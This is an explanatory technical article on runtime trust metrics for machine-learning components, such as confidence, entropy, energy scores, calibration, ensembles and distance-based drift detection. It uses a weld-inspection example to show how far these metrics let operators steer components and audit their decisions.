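# Runtime trust metrics for AI components: do uncertainty and distance signals let operators audit automated decisions?

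## What runtime trust metrics are and what operators use them for

A runtime trust metric is a number that a software system computes during use, alongside a machine-learning model's output, to indicate how far a person can rely on that output. It may be a confidence level, the distance between a new input and the model's training data, or a score for how unfamiliar the input is. Engineers want such numbers because a model learns its behaviour from examples, no written specification covers every case it will meet, and its wrong answers have the same form as its right ones. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 academic and industry publications on watching models in use, and they note that the true answers are often unavailable while a system runs. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and the metric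 serves as a substitute until then.

### Components, operators and two uses of a signal

An AI component is a software unit that contains a trained model, takes inputs and returns outputs inside a larger system. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a Renault production line for rear-axle parts, where a specialist checks photographs of every weld and marks it compliant, not compliant or unknown. Unknown welds get a deeper technical evaluation. Robots do the welding and nearly all the welds are good, so the inspector's attention is likely to flag. Renault therefore began work on a model that makes a preliminary judgement.

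A public competition, *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, later wrote a specification for the problem. The component receives a photograph and returns OK, KO (defective) or UNKNOWN. The competition's instructions, *How to build your AI component*, also allow it to return a probability for each answer and an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which measures how much a photograph differs from the expected images. A score of 1 marks the boundary between expected and OOD images. The evaluators judge the component only by what it returns.

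An operator is in much the same position, running or supervising a component without having developed it, and sees its outputs and signals but little else. Operators can still steer the component by passing an output, deferring the case (taking it over or leaving it without an answer), stopping the component, or moving the threshold, which is the score at which the system passes, flags or rejects an output. *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* (Darling, Hesu and colleagues, 2026) requires that a measurement trigger a specific action, such as alerting the operator or switching to a fallback procedure. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) assigns the task of raising alerts to a separate monitoring component within the system.

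Auditing happens later, when someone other than the developer checks what the system decided, on what basis, and how often it was wrong. Kaakai and Raffi propose a layout that allows for both steering and auditing. A monitor runs beside the model and receives its inputs and outputs. A controller, which handles the steering, combines the monitor's result with the model's answer into a final "safe output". Another unit collects operational data for slower offline analysis, which may lead engineers to retune the monitor. An auditor would work from this collected data and would want at least the input, the output, the signal, the threshold in force at the time and the operator's response. Many monitoring tools may not keep these records. Naveed and colleagues found that half of the publications they reviewed support logging and nearly half do not mention it.

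### The RUM framework

The subject takes its present form from RUM, a framework that Gonzalez, Cantat and Pasini (2025) presented in *Introducing RUM* at a symposium in November 2025. RUM stands for Robustness, Uncertainty and Monitoring (Braunschweig, Cornell and colleagues, *Reports of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's 2025 Fall Symposium Series*). It concerns "trustworthy AI components", which Gonzalez and colleagues describe as software units that embed "both pure and statistical functions" in real-world systems. In programming, a pure function always returns the same output for the same input and has no other effects.

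Gonzalez and colleagues argue that an AI component is an indivisible unit, and that engineers have to understand its behaviour across specification, development, operation and updating. They contrast this with evaluations that centre on the model. The difference matters to an operator because removing a filter that rejects dark photographs, for example, changes a weld classifier's error rate even though the model stays the same. Their framework also offers a set of trust metrics for the component's whole life, and "AI Blueprints" meant to support monitoring during use, human involvement and maintenance over time.

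Many of these metrics are "of non-aggregative nature", which suggests that they give separate readings rather than one overall trust score. Earlier work often combined indicators instead. *Developing and Operating Artificial Intelligence Models in Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) proposed combining runtime indicators into a single trustworthiness score, which could then guide the system's own adaptation. Gonzalez and Pasini work at IRT SystemX, a French research institute that also organised the weld competition, according to its *Kick-off of the Welding Quality Detection Challenge* (2025). The competition's *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* also produces a single score, a weighted mean of six others: 30% for performance, 25% for robustness, 20% for spotting OOD images, 15% for uncertainty, and 5% each for unseen weld types and gradual drift.

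Merging the scores with those weights hides which one is low. A component with perfect marks except for a zero on uncertainty gets 0.85 out of 1, and so does one with perfect marks except for 0.25 on spotting OOD images. The tie may be acceptable to a jury that ranks competition entries on test data, but an operator would have to ignore the first component's stated probabilities and monitor the camera that feeds the second.

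The main reason to keep the signals separate is that they measure different things. *Introducing RUM*, which announces a series of research articles, is only part of the case for doing so.

### Intended conditions, familiar inputs and wrong outputs

An operator may want to know whether the component is working within its intended conditions, whether a given input resembles the model's training data (the source data), or whether a given output is likely to be wrong. People easily confuse these questions.

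Engineers specify the intended operating conditions in advance as the operational design domain (ODD). For the weld component, *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge* limits image luminosity to between 60 and 140 lumens, the rotation of the seam to 10 degrees either way, and the shift in the part's position to 5 millimetres. Outside these limits, the component has to return UNKNOWN, and the image goes to the operator. A photograph can meet every limit and still show a type of seam that is absent from the source data, or a familiar seam with a hairline crack that the model misses. Researchers call an input that a particular model gets wrong out-of-model-scope (OMS), whether or not the input is unusual. A model may also correctly classify a photograph that is too murky to meet the ODD limits.

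France's national testing laboratory, LNE, tested Kaakai and Raffi's weld monitor on 11,000 images. The monitor raised an alarm for 90% to 100% of the badly blurred, dark or overexposed images, depending on the image defect, and 68% to 79% of its alarms were correct. These are respectable results for detecting images outside the intended conditions. However, LNE counted an alarm as correct if the image was noisy, whether or not the model had judged the weld correctly, so the figures do not measure how many misjudged welds the monitor would have caught. The two are related, since the model's accuracy dropped sharply outside the permitted brightness range, but this average drop does not show which individual outputs were wrong.

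The competition protocol likewise tests OOD scores against the informal criterion "Is the weld sufficiently visible?" and tests uncertainty separately. In its list of trustworthiness properties, the European Defence Agency also treats the ability to identify data significantly different from the training data and the quality of confidence estimates as distinct measures of reliability. Naveed and colleagues caution that a monitor may detect a shift in the data as a whole that has no effect on the model's performance.

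*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* takes a more hopeful view, arguing that recent methods can extract "meaningful surrogates of system performance" from unlabelled inputs, so that a system can react to deviations as they arise. Whether a surrogate is meaningful depends on how well it identifies errors, which can be measured in several ways.

### One signal and 1,000 decisions

Suppose a component makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A signal flags 100 of the 1,000 for review, and 30 of those are wrong.

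| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Passed | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The signal catches 30 of the 50 errors, or 60%. Flagging 100 decisions at random would have caught about five, so the signal is informative. Only 30% of its flags are justified, so the reviewer checks 70 sound decisions to find the 30 bad ones. The 900 decisions that pass without review still contain 20 errors, a rate of 2.2% compared with 5% in the whole set.

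Handing the 100 flagged cases to a person is called deferral, and its benefit depends on how accurately that person reviews them. A reviewer who corrects all 30 mistakes and changes nothing else reduces total errors from 50 to 20. If the reviewer also overturns one in ten of the 70 correct decisions, that adds seven errors, for a total of 27.

The table describes the signal at one threshold. Ranking quality is how well a score places wrong outputs below right ones across all thresholds, and its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has 950 × 50 = 47,500 pairs of right and wrong outputs. If the flag were the whole signal, 26,400 pairs would be in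 the correct order and 19,700 would be tied, giving an AUROC of 0.76. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't help in choosing a threshold. The weld competition scores OOD detection by AUROC, so the boundary at 1 doesn't affect the result.

A component is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its observed accuracy, so that outputs given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. To check this, an evaluator groups outputs by stated confidence, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more outputs.

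If the component attaches a confidence of 95% to each of its 1,000 decisions and gets 950 right, it is perfectly calibrated. But an auditor can't use these scores to choose which cases to check. Because every decision has the same score, any threshold flags all of them or none, and the AUROC is 0.5. The auditor could predict that the batch contains 50 errors, but not which decisions they are. A component can also rank its outputs perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it attaches 99% to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one, a threshold between the two values would catch every error, even though every answer scored at 98% is wrong.

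A component can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on the cases that matter most. Only 500 of the 22,851 images in the weld dataset show a defect, so a component that gave every weld a 98% chance of being sound would be almost perfectly calibrated across the dataset but badly overconfident about each defective weld. The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* computes calibration separately for sound and defective welds because of this imbalance.

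Calibration is still necessary for an operator who wants to set a threshold from the penalties for each decision, because the component's stated probabilities must match how often defects actually occur. Under the protocol, the penalty for a defective weld is 3,000 units if it is passed as OK and 41 if it is marked UNKNOWN. For a sound weld, the penalties are 0.4 and 20. Passing a weld therefore has a lower average penalty than deferring it only if the chance of a defect is below about 0.7%. A component that gave a 0.5% chance of a defect when the true chance was 2% would pass welds that it should send to the operator, however well it ranked them.

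### When a signal would make decisions auditable

A runtime signal can support an audit only if the decisions it flags contain many more errors than the rest. Darling and colleagues report early evidence of this from a system that detects drones in images, which was less likely to be correct when its uncertainty was high. They estimated uncertainty mainly with ensembles, which are groups of models whose answers can be compared. They regard the result as preliminary and leave open how high uncertainty should be before the system raises an alert or declines to decide.

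The signal also has to keep tracking errors when conditions change, which is when an operator most needs it. A threshold that worked on last year's photographs may work badly on photographs from a new camera, and the number itself may not reveal this. Published work offers limited reassurance. Naveed and colleagues found that about 13% of the publications they reviewed evaluate monitoring in an industrial setting. More than half rely on laboratory experiments, simulations and similar tests, and almost a quarter offer only a small example or an argument.

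Operators also have to act well on the signal. Darling and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms desensitise operators, who may then ignore a genuine threat. The reviewer in the example above sees 70 false alarms for every 30 real ones, even though the signal does six times better than chance.

Finally, someone has to be able to check the record against outcomes. This is harder than keeping a log, because deferral determines which outcomes become known. The reviewer learns whether the 100 flagged decisions were correct, but the 20 errors among the other 900 stay hidden unless someone inspects some of the cases that passed. A random sample of 100 of those passed cases would contain about two errors on average and might easily contain none.

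## How uncertainty in an output is measured

The simplest runtime signals use numbers that a classifier has already computed. Just before a neural network answers, it produces one raw output, or logit, for each possible answer. A higher logit favours its answer more strongly, but logits have no fixed scale, can be negative and don't add up to a set total.

### Three scores from one set of raw outputs

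Suppose a weld classifier can answer "sound", "cracked" or "porous", and its raw outputs for one photograph are 4, 2 and 1. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. It takes the exponential of each raw output z and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponentials here are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The largest, 84.4%, is the maximum softmax probability, which many systems display as the model's confidence.

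Entropy uses the whole list of probabilities. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a university textbook, defines it as the sum below, which gives a result in bits when the logarithm has base 2:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability. With three possible answers, it peaks at 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely. The output for the photograph above has an entropy of 0.76 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 1.7 equally likely answers (2 to the power 0.76). Outputs with the same maximum probability can have different entropies. Probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% give 0.97 bits, while 60%, 20% and 20% give 1.37 bits. When there are only two possible answers, entropy and maximum probability rank outputs by uncertainty in the same order.

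The energy score goes back to the raw outputs. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed it as a way to spot inputs unlike the training data. In its basic form it is the negative natural logarithm of the softmax sum:

E = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In the example, the energy is −log 64.7, or −4.17. Higher (less negative) energy suggests a more unusual input. A second photograph with raw outputs of 1, −1 and −2, each 3 lower than the first photograph's, has the same softmax probabilities and entropy, but its energy is −1.17. The energy changes because it depends on the overall level of the raw outputs, while softmax depends only on the differences between them.

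Liu and colleagues report an example from a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. A familiar picture and a picture of a house number had maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. They argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. The argument is incomplete because training rewards only the softmax probability of the correct answer. Adding a constant to all the raw outputs for an input changes its energy but not that probability, so ordinary training doesn't directly control the overall level of the outputs, which energy measures. Experiments are needed to determine whether familiar inputs end up with lower energy. A second version of the method does control this level, by retraining the network on a set of unusual images with a penalty whenever their energy is too low or that of familiar images is too high.

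### Why a softmax probability is not an error rate

The figure of 84.4% comes from the softmax formula, not from a count of errors. The formula converts any raw outputs into numbers that add up to 1, even when the input is a photograph of a cat, which the weld classifier would still have to label sound, cracked or porous.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed how misleading an image classifier's maximum softmax probability can be as a measure of confidence. On test pictures that the classifiers got wrong, it averaged 86% for handwritten digits, 80% for a set of pictures in 10 categories and 66% for a set in 100 categories. When they fed random noise to the digit classifier, it averaged 91%.

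The noise result is the stronger evidence. A perfectly calibrated component can still give wrong answers with high confidence, as with the one that attached 95% to all 1,000 of its decisions. But random noise contains no digit, so the classifier's 91% confidence cannot be the probability that it named the right digit. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute such scores partly to the exponential function, which turns small differences between raw outputs into large differences between probabilities.

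Wrong answers tended to have a lower maximum probability than right ones, so this probability can still help to rank outputs even if it misstates the chance that an answer is correct. A score closely related to entropy gave results highly correlated with those from the maximum probability, which suggests that entropy may add little in practice.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warned that people often mistake softmax output for model confidence. A network fits one function to its training data, and that function may keep rising far from those data, so softmax can give a probability near 1 for a kind of input that was absent from training. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of monitors for systems such as self-driving cars, lists overconfidence among the basic problems of neural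 networks and concludes that raw output scores cannot serve as failure detectors without further work.

### Temperature scaling

The usual repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every raw output by one positive number, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

qₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them less even. With T = 2, the probabilities in the weld example become 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%, and the entropy rises from 0.76 to 1.31 bits. The most probable answer stays the same, so the model's accuracy does too. Engineers choose the T that makes the correct answers most probable overall on labelled examples kept out of training.

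*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) tested temperature scaling on image and text classifiers. For a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 categories, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method that fitted thousands of numbers instead of one raised the gap to 25.5% because it overfitted the small held-out set. Temperature scaling did not help on a set of news stories where the gap was already below 1%.

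They attribute the original overconfidence to training that continues after the network has classified nearly all its training examples correctly, when it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, have since tracked this process in newer image models and in a language model fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. Calibration was best early in training, then worsened while accuracy rose only slightly. One image classifier, trained for 200 passes over its data, was best calibrated at around pass 60. They propose keeping a copy of the model from that stage and penalising the final model for departing from the copy's predictions. They report better calibration than existing methods across eight models, but only a developer who controls the training can use this method.

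Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of a model's raw outputs that never changes its answers. They also prove that raising the temperature always increases the entropy of a classifier's output, unless all its answers are already equally likely. They warn that if the model makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which pushes every confidence to 100%. A small sample of welds with few defects could easily produce this result. One safeguard they suggest is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that the adjustment can never make the model more confident.

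Temperature scaling does much less for an operator who wants to know which outputs to check. Suppose there are two possible answers, and d is the gap between their raw outputs. The maximum probability is then:

1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

A larger gap gives a higher probability at any temperature, so changing the temperature does not affect the order of the outputs or their AUROC. A gap of 2 gives 88.1% at T = 1 and 73.1% at T = 2, so a threshold of 88.1% at T = 1 flags the same cases as a threshold of 73.1% at T = 2. If the developer recalibrates the component by raising T to 2 and the operator leaves the threshold at 88.1%, many more cases will need review.

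With three or more answers the order can change, because the probability left over may belong to one rival or be shared among several. Compare two photographs:

| Raw outputs | Maximum probability at T = 1 | Maximum probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 0 | 88.1% | 72.1% |
| 3, 0, 0 | 90.9% | 69.1% |

The second photograph starts with the higher confidence and ends with the lower. With three answers and T = 2, the formula allows such a swap only if the odds against the favoured answer differ by less than a factor of two between the photographs. With more answers, swaps can occur at larger differences, but the order still changes little when most inputs have only one or two serious alternatives to the favoured answer.

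Temperature scaling also makes components easier to compare. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses it to remove differences in overall confidence between models, which can hide other differences in their calibration. An operator choosing between two suppliers has the same problem, since 90% confidence may mean something different for one supplier's component than for the other's.

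### Several predictions for one input

All the scores so far come from a single network, which may be confidently wrong where another network trained on the same data would not be. An ensemble tests for this by comparing the outputs of several networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends training five networks on the full dataset. The networks differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples, which is enough for them to learn different solutions. The ensemble's output is the average of their probabilities, and the spread around that average shows how much their predictions differ.

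Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that performance got worse when they gave each network a different random sample of the data to make the networks differ more. A sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks usually do better with more data.

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on and, without otherwise changing the trained network, run the same input through it many times with different units switched off. They use the average of the results as the prediction and the spread as a measure of its uncertainty.

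Gal and Ghahramani measure uncertainty by running a model repeatedly with dropout, which switches off random units, and taking the spread of its outputs. They justify this with a proof that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which weighs a range of plausible parameter values by how well they fit the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt this interpretation when engineers choose the share of units to switch off without reference to the training data, because a true Bayesian range would depend on those data. They find it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble whose members share most of their parts. The dispute matters to operators because the spread depends partly on the share of units switched off, typically 10% to 50%. The spread therefore has no absolute meaning, and two components' spreads may not be comparable.

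Disagreement should shrink as the training set grows, because more examples leave less room for different solutions. Valdenegro-Toro tested this by comparing several methods on small artificial problems. Ensembles performed best, and their uncertainty clearly dropped as examples were added. With Monte Carlo dropout, uncertainty dropped when the task was to choose between two classes but stayed about the same when the task was to predict a number. Because these are toy problems, the results show that the methods can behave differently, but not which is better for weld photographs.

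### Noise in the data and disagreement between models

With several predictions, an engineer can split the total uncertainty into two parts. The total is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. The first part is the average of the individual models' entropies, which represents noise in the data, such as a photograph too blurred for anyone to judge. The second part is whatever remains, and it represents disagreement between the models:

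disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Suppose four models each estimate the chance that a weld is defective. The table gives the results in bits for three photographs.

| The four estimates | Average | Total entropy | Data noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1%, 1%, 99%, 99% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

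The first two photographs have the same average and total entropy, but they call for different responses. The first is ambiguous to every model, so the operator might take a better picture or inspect the weld directly. For the second, each model gives a nearly certain answer, and half of them must be wrong. That picture may be clear, and the developer might resolve the conflict by training on more welds of that type. A log that keeps only the average would show 50% for both photographs, so an auditor could not tell them apart.

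The third photograph may show a sound weld or a hairline crack that all four models missed. Models trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and neither part of the split will reveal it. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, describe a related weakness in standard Bayesian models. These models fix their range of plausible settings before a new input arrives, so if all those settings give the same answer for an unfamiliar input, the reported uncertainty stays low.

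The split also depends on each model's own probabilities. If every model is overconfident, the estimate of data noise will be too low. Valdenegro-Toro adds that the estimate is valid only for inputs like the training data, because the models learned to estimate noise from those data. Operators therefore have the least reason to trust the split when an input is unfamiliar.

The same idea applies to components that predict a number. Suppose two models estimate the thickness of a part at 4 mm and 6 mm, and each gives its estimate a variance of 0.25. The average estimate is 5 mm. The data noise is the average variance, 0.25, and the disagreement is the variance between the two estimates, 1.0. The total variance is their sum, 1.25, so the standard deviation is about 1.1 mm.

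### What each signal requires and what an operator can read from it

| Signal | What it needs | Extra cost at runtime | What an operator can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | The model's probabilities | Almost none | How strongly the model favours its answer |
| Entropy | The model's probabilities | Almost none | Whether other answers remain plausible to the model |
| Energy score | Raw outputs, and familiar examples for setting a threshold | Almost none | How unusual the input looks, if shown as a rank among familiar inputs |
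| Temperature scaling | Probabilities and held-out labelled examples | Almost none | A percentage closer to observed accuracy, if conditions have not changed |
| Ensemble | Several trained networks, usually five | About five times the computation and memory | How many networks agree |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A network trained with dropout, and access to its internals | One full run of the network per prediction | How often the answer changes between runs |

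For the last two signals, the delay depends on the hardware. If one prediction takes 40 milliseconds, five in a row take 200, which may be too slow for a moving production line. Gal and Ghahramani point out that running the predictions in parallel avoids the added delay, though it requires the same total computation.

The measures an operator can compute also depend on which outputs the supplier exposes. The components in the French weld competition may return a probability for each answer, but they don't have to return raw outputs. Someone outside the development team can compute the maximum and the entropy from the probabilities alone. They can also apply temperature scaling, which Mattei and Loureiro show gives the same result on probabilities as on raw outputs. They cannot compute the energy score, because softmax discards the overall level of the raw outputs. Only the supplier or someone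 else with access to the network can provide ensemble or dropout estimates.

The signals also differ in how easily a person without statistical training can misread them. An energy of −4.17 means nothing on its own, and some software reverses the sign so that higher values mean more familiar inputs. A display could instead say that the photograph is more unusual than 97% of those in a reference set. A softmax probability of 84% is easy to misread because it looks like the chance of being right, even if nobody has checked whether it is. An ensemble's vote, such as "four of five models classified this weld as sound", is easier to understand, but it doesn't mean that the weld has an 80% chance of being sound. The five models were trained on the same photographs and are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

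## How distance from the source data and from intended conditions is measured

A model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs, so engineers also measure how unusual an input is. They can do this without the model's answer, but they need a definition of distance and either a record of the source data or a list of the intended conditions.

### Distance for a single input

Straight-line distance from the average of the source data is a misleading measure when features vary together. Suppose a monitor records the width and brightness of the seam in each weld photograph, rescaled so that both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the source data, wider seams tend to be brighter, with a correlation of 0.8. One new photograph scores 2 on both features, while another scores 2 for width and −2 for brightness. Both are 2.8 from the average, but only the first fits the pattern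 in the source data.

Mahalanobis distance takes that pattern into account:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new input's list of features, μ is the average of the source data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. For two rescaled features with correlation r, the formula becomes:

d² = (x₁² − 2r·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − r²)

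The wide, bright seam has a squared distance of (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 4.4, so its distance is 2.1. The wide, dark seam has a squared distance of (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40, so its distance is 6.3. If the features followed a normal distribution, about 11% of source photographs would lie farther from the average than the bright seam, and about two in a billion would lie farther than the dark one. Real features rarely follow that distribution so far from the average, so a developer would do better to count how many held-out photographs lie farther out.

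Mahalanobis distance also assumes that the source data form a single cloud. If half the photographs come from a bright day shift and half from a dim night shift, the average falls in the gap between them. A photograph of medium brightness then gets a distance near 0, even though the source data contain nothing like it. Engineers can compute a separate average for each group. They can also use nearest-neighbour distance, which is the distance from the new input to the closest source example. Measuring to the tenth closest instead prevents one stray example from making the region around it count as familiar. Nearest-neighbour methods require the monitor to store the source examples, or a sample of them, and search them for every input.

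### How the choice of features decides what is far

Euclidean distance between raw pixel values can rate a slight change in lighting as more unusual than a crack. In a grey photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, brightening every pixel by 10 levels produces an image at a distance of √(10,000 × 10²) = 1,000 from the original. A hairline crack that darkens 50 pixels by 100 levels produces a distance of √(50 × 100²), or about 707.

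Engineers usually measure distance in the model's feature space, the numbers that a late layer of the network computes from an image. Training shapes these numbers to separate the possible answers, so a harmless change in lighting may barely affect them. But a network that inspects welds and has seen few cracks may not have learned to represent them, so a cracked weld may produce numbers close to those of sound welds. The network would then wrongly pass the weld, and the distance would be too small to flag the error.

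Engineers often reduce the number of features as well. *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)*, a post by the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, demonstrates this on traffic signs, keeping only enough combined features to explain 85% of the variation in the data. This saves computation, but the distance measure could miss an input that is unusual only in ways that familiar images hardly vary.

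Even a well-chosen distance measures how familiar an input is rather than how wrong the prediction is. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations, therefore recommends testing scores on both familiar and deliberately shifted cases before using the scores as guardrails.

One way to connect distance with error is to record past errors by region. *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction* (2026) groups inputs into clusters in feature space and stores an error figure for each cluster. When an input arrives, the monitor finds its most probable cluster and looks up the error figure. If the figure fails a preset condition, the system uses a fallback without running the model. Otherwise it returns the prediction with a range around it, so a prediction of 200 with an error figure of 15%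 has a range of 170 to 230. An operator can use that range more easily than a distance of 6.3. However, some cluster is always the most probable, even for an input far from all of them, so the lookup alone can give an unusual input that cluster's low error figure.

### SafeML and windows of recent inputs

SafeML compares a window of recent inputs with the source data. For each feature, it computes an empirical cumulative distribution for both datasets, which gives the share of inputs at or below each value, and measures the difference between the two distributions.

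Suppose five source photographs have brightness readings of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 lumens, and the five latest have 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference between the two sets in the share of readings at or below any one value. Here it is 0.4, because two of the five source readings are at or below 90 lumens, none of the recent ones are, and no other value gives a larger difference. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which readings would have to move to turn one set into the other, here 20 lumens. If the recent readings were all above 200, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would be at its maximum of 1, while the Wasserstein distance would keep growing as the readings rose. All five recent photographs lie within the weld component's permitted range of 60 to 140 lumens, so checking each one against that range would have flagged none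 of them.

Five readings are too few to tell a real change from chance. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, chose the window size by power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to reliably detect a difference of a given size. They used a driving simulator in which a model classified drivers as safe, moderate or dangerous. The analysis called for at most 91 samples. They added a 30% margin and settled on 120, which is four seconds of simulated driving.

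To set the threshold, they start with the distance between the source data and the test examples that the model got wrong. They then raise it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation until false alarms are acceptably rare. In use, the system can collect more data when a distance is slightly above the threshold and alert the operator when it is far above.

Wrongly classified examples lay farther from the source data. For one classifier, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance averaged 0.083 for wrong examples and 0.019 for right ones. But the researchers had sorted the examples into right and wrong before measuring, which a running system cannot do. When they tested alarms on mixed windows, they counted an alarm as correct if all 120 answers in the window were wrong and as false if 80% were right. This leaves out every window in between and means that a window with 24 errors should pass without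 an alarm. Even on this easy comparison, the balance of correct to false alarms was much worse for dangerous drivers than for moderate ones.

They also tried SafeML on photographs of German traffic signs, where it completely separated right answers from wrong ones. Their network was 99.73% accurate, which left few errors to test on, so they removed one type of sign from its training data. Most of the errors then came from that type. The result shows that SafeML can detect a type of sign the network has never seen, but it gives little evidence about errors on familiar signs.

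SafeML's result describes the window as a whole, not the individual decisions in it. One strange input among 120 can change the empirical distribution by at most 1/120, or about 0.008, so a single dangerous case will usually go unnoticed. An alarm applies to all 120 decisions, and an auditor cannot tell from it which ones were wrong. The alarm also comes late, because a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 56 metres while the window fills.

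A later version converts the distance into an estimated error rate. Fraunhofer IESE's demonstration takes 1,500 batches of 50 traffic-sign images, many degraded with effects such as blur and fog, and fits a curve relating each batch's distance to the model's error rate. The curve estimated error rates of 0% to 11% for ten ordinary batches and 88% to 100% for ten batches of house numbers. For a person detector, the method estimated error rates of 1% to 15% on familiar images and 43% to 47% on street scenes from another dataset. Fraunhofer IESE does not compare the street-scene estimates with the detector's actual errors, so they show that the scenes differ from the familiar images but do not establish that the detector fails on nearly half of them. The method's accuracy also depends on whether new conditions harm the model's performance in the same way as blur and fog.

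SafeML's developers describe it as independent of the model. This is true of the comparison itself, but both traffic-sign demonstrations use features taken from inside the network. An operator who receives only the component's answers could therefore run SafeML on brightness readings but not on those features.

### Checks on intended conditions

A rule check compares a measured condition, such as position, rainfall or image brightness, with a limit in the operational design domain (ODD). It needs no access to the model and gives a reason anyone on the production line can understand. For example, if a weld camera measures 152 lumens against a limit of 140, the operator knows to look at the lamp.

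The effect of a rule is also easier to quantify than that of a distance measure. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) considers a component that recognises stop signs on German roads. Its developers can estimate how often cars cross the border and how reliably GPS detects the crossing. For a general detector of unusual inputs, they have enough ordinary images to measure the false alarm rate, but no representative sample of unusual images to measure the detection rate. A detection rate measured on images of house numbers is weak evidence of the rate on next year's stop signs. Kläs and colleagues therefore recommend such detectors as a last line of defence and doubt that a numerical safety argument should rely on them.

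Rules cover only the conditions that someone thought of beforehand. If Germany redesigned its stop signs, a car inside the country would still pass the GPS check but encounter signs that were not in the model's training data.

### The uncertainty wrapper

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) proposes a wrapper that uses readable conditions to derive a limit on the chance of error. The wrapper treats the model as a black box and covers three causes of error: the model's own limits, poor input quality, and use outside the intended conditions.

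For input quality, developers choose factors that a person would recognise, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and measure them with sensors or separate software. A decision tree then sorts cases by these factors. It might first separate rainy cases from dry ones, then split the dry cases by whether it is dark. Each path ends in a leaf, a group of cases in which the model errs at a similar rate. Developers grow the tree on one dataset and measure each leaf's error rate on another, which has to represent the conditions in which the model will be used.

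The wrapper reports an upper bound for the leaf and not the observed error rate. Suppose the leaf for dark, rainy images contains 200 calibration cases and the model got all of them right. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were u, the chance of 200 correct answers in a row would be (1 − u)²⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 0.1% gives the bound at 99.9% confidence:

u = 1 − 0.001^(1/200) ≈ 3.4%

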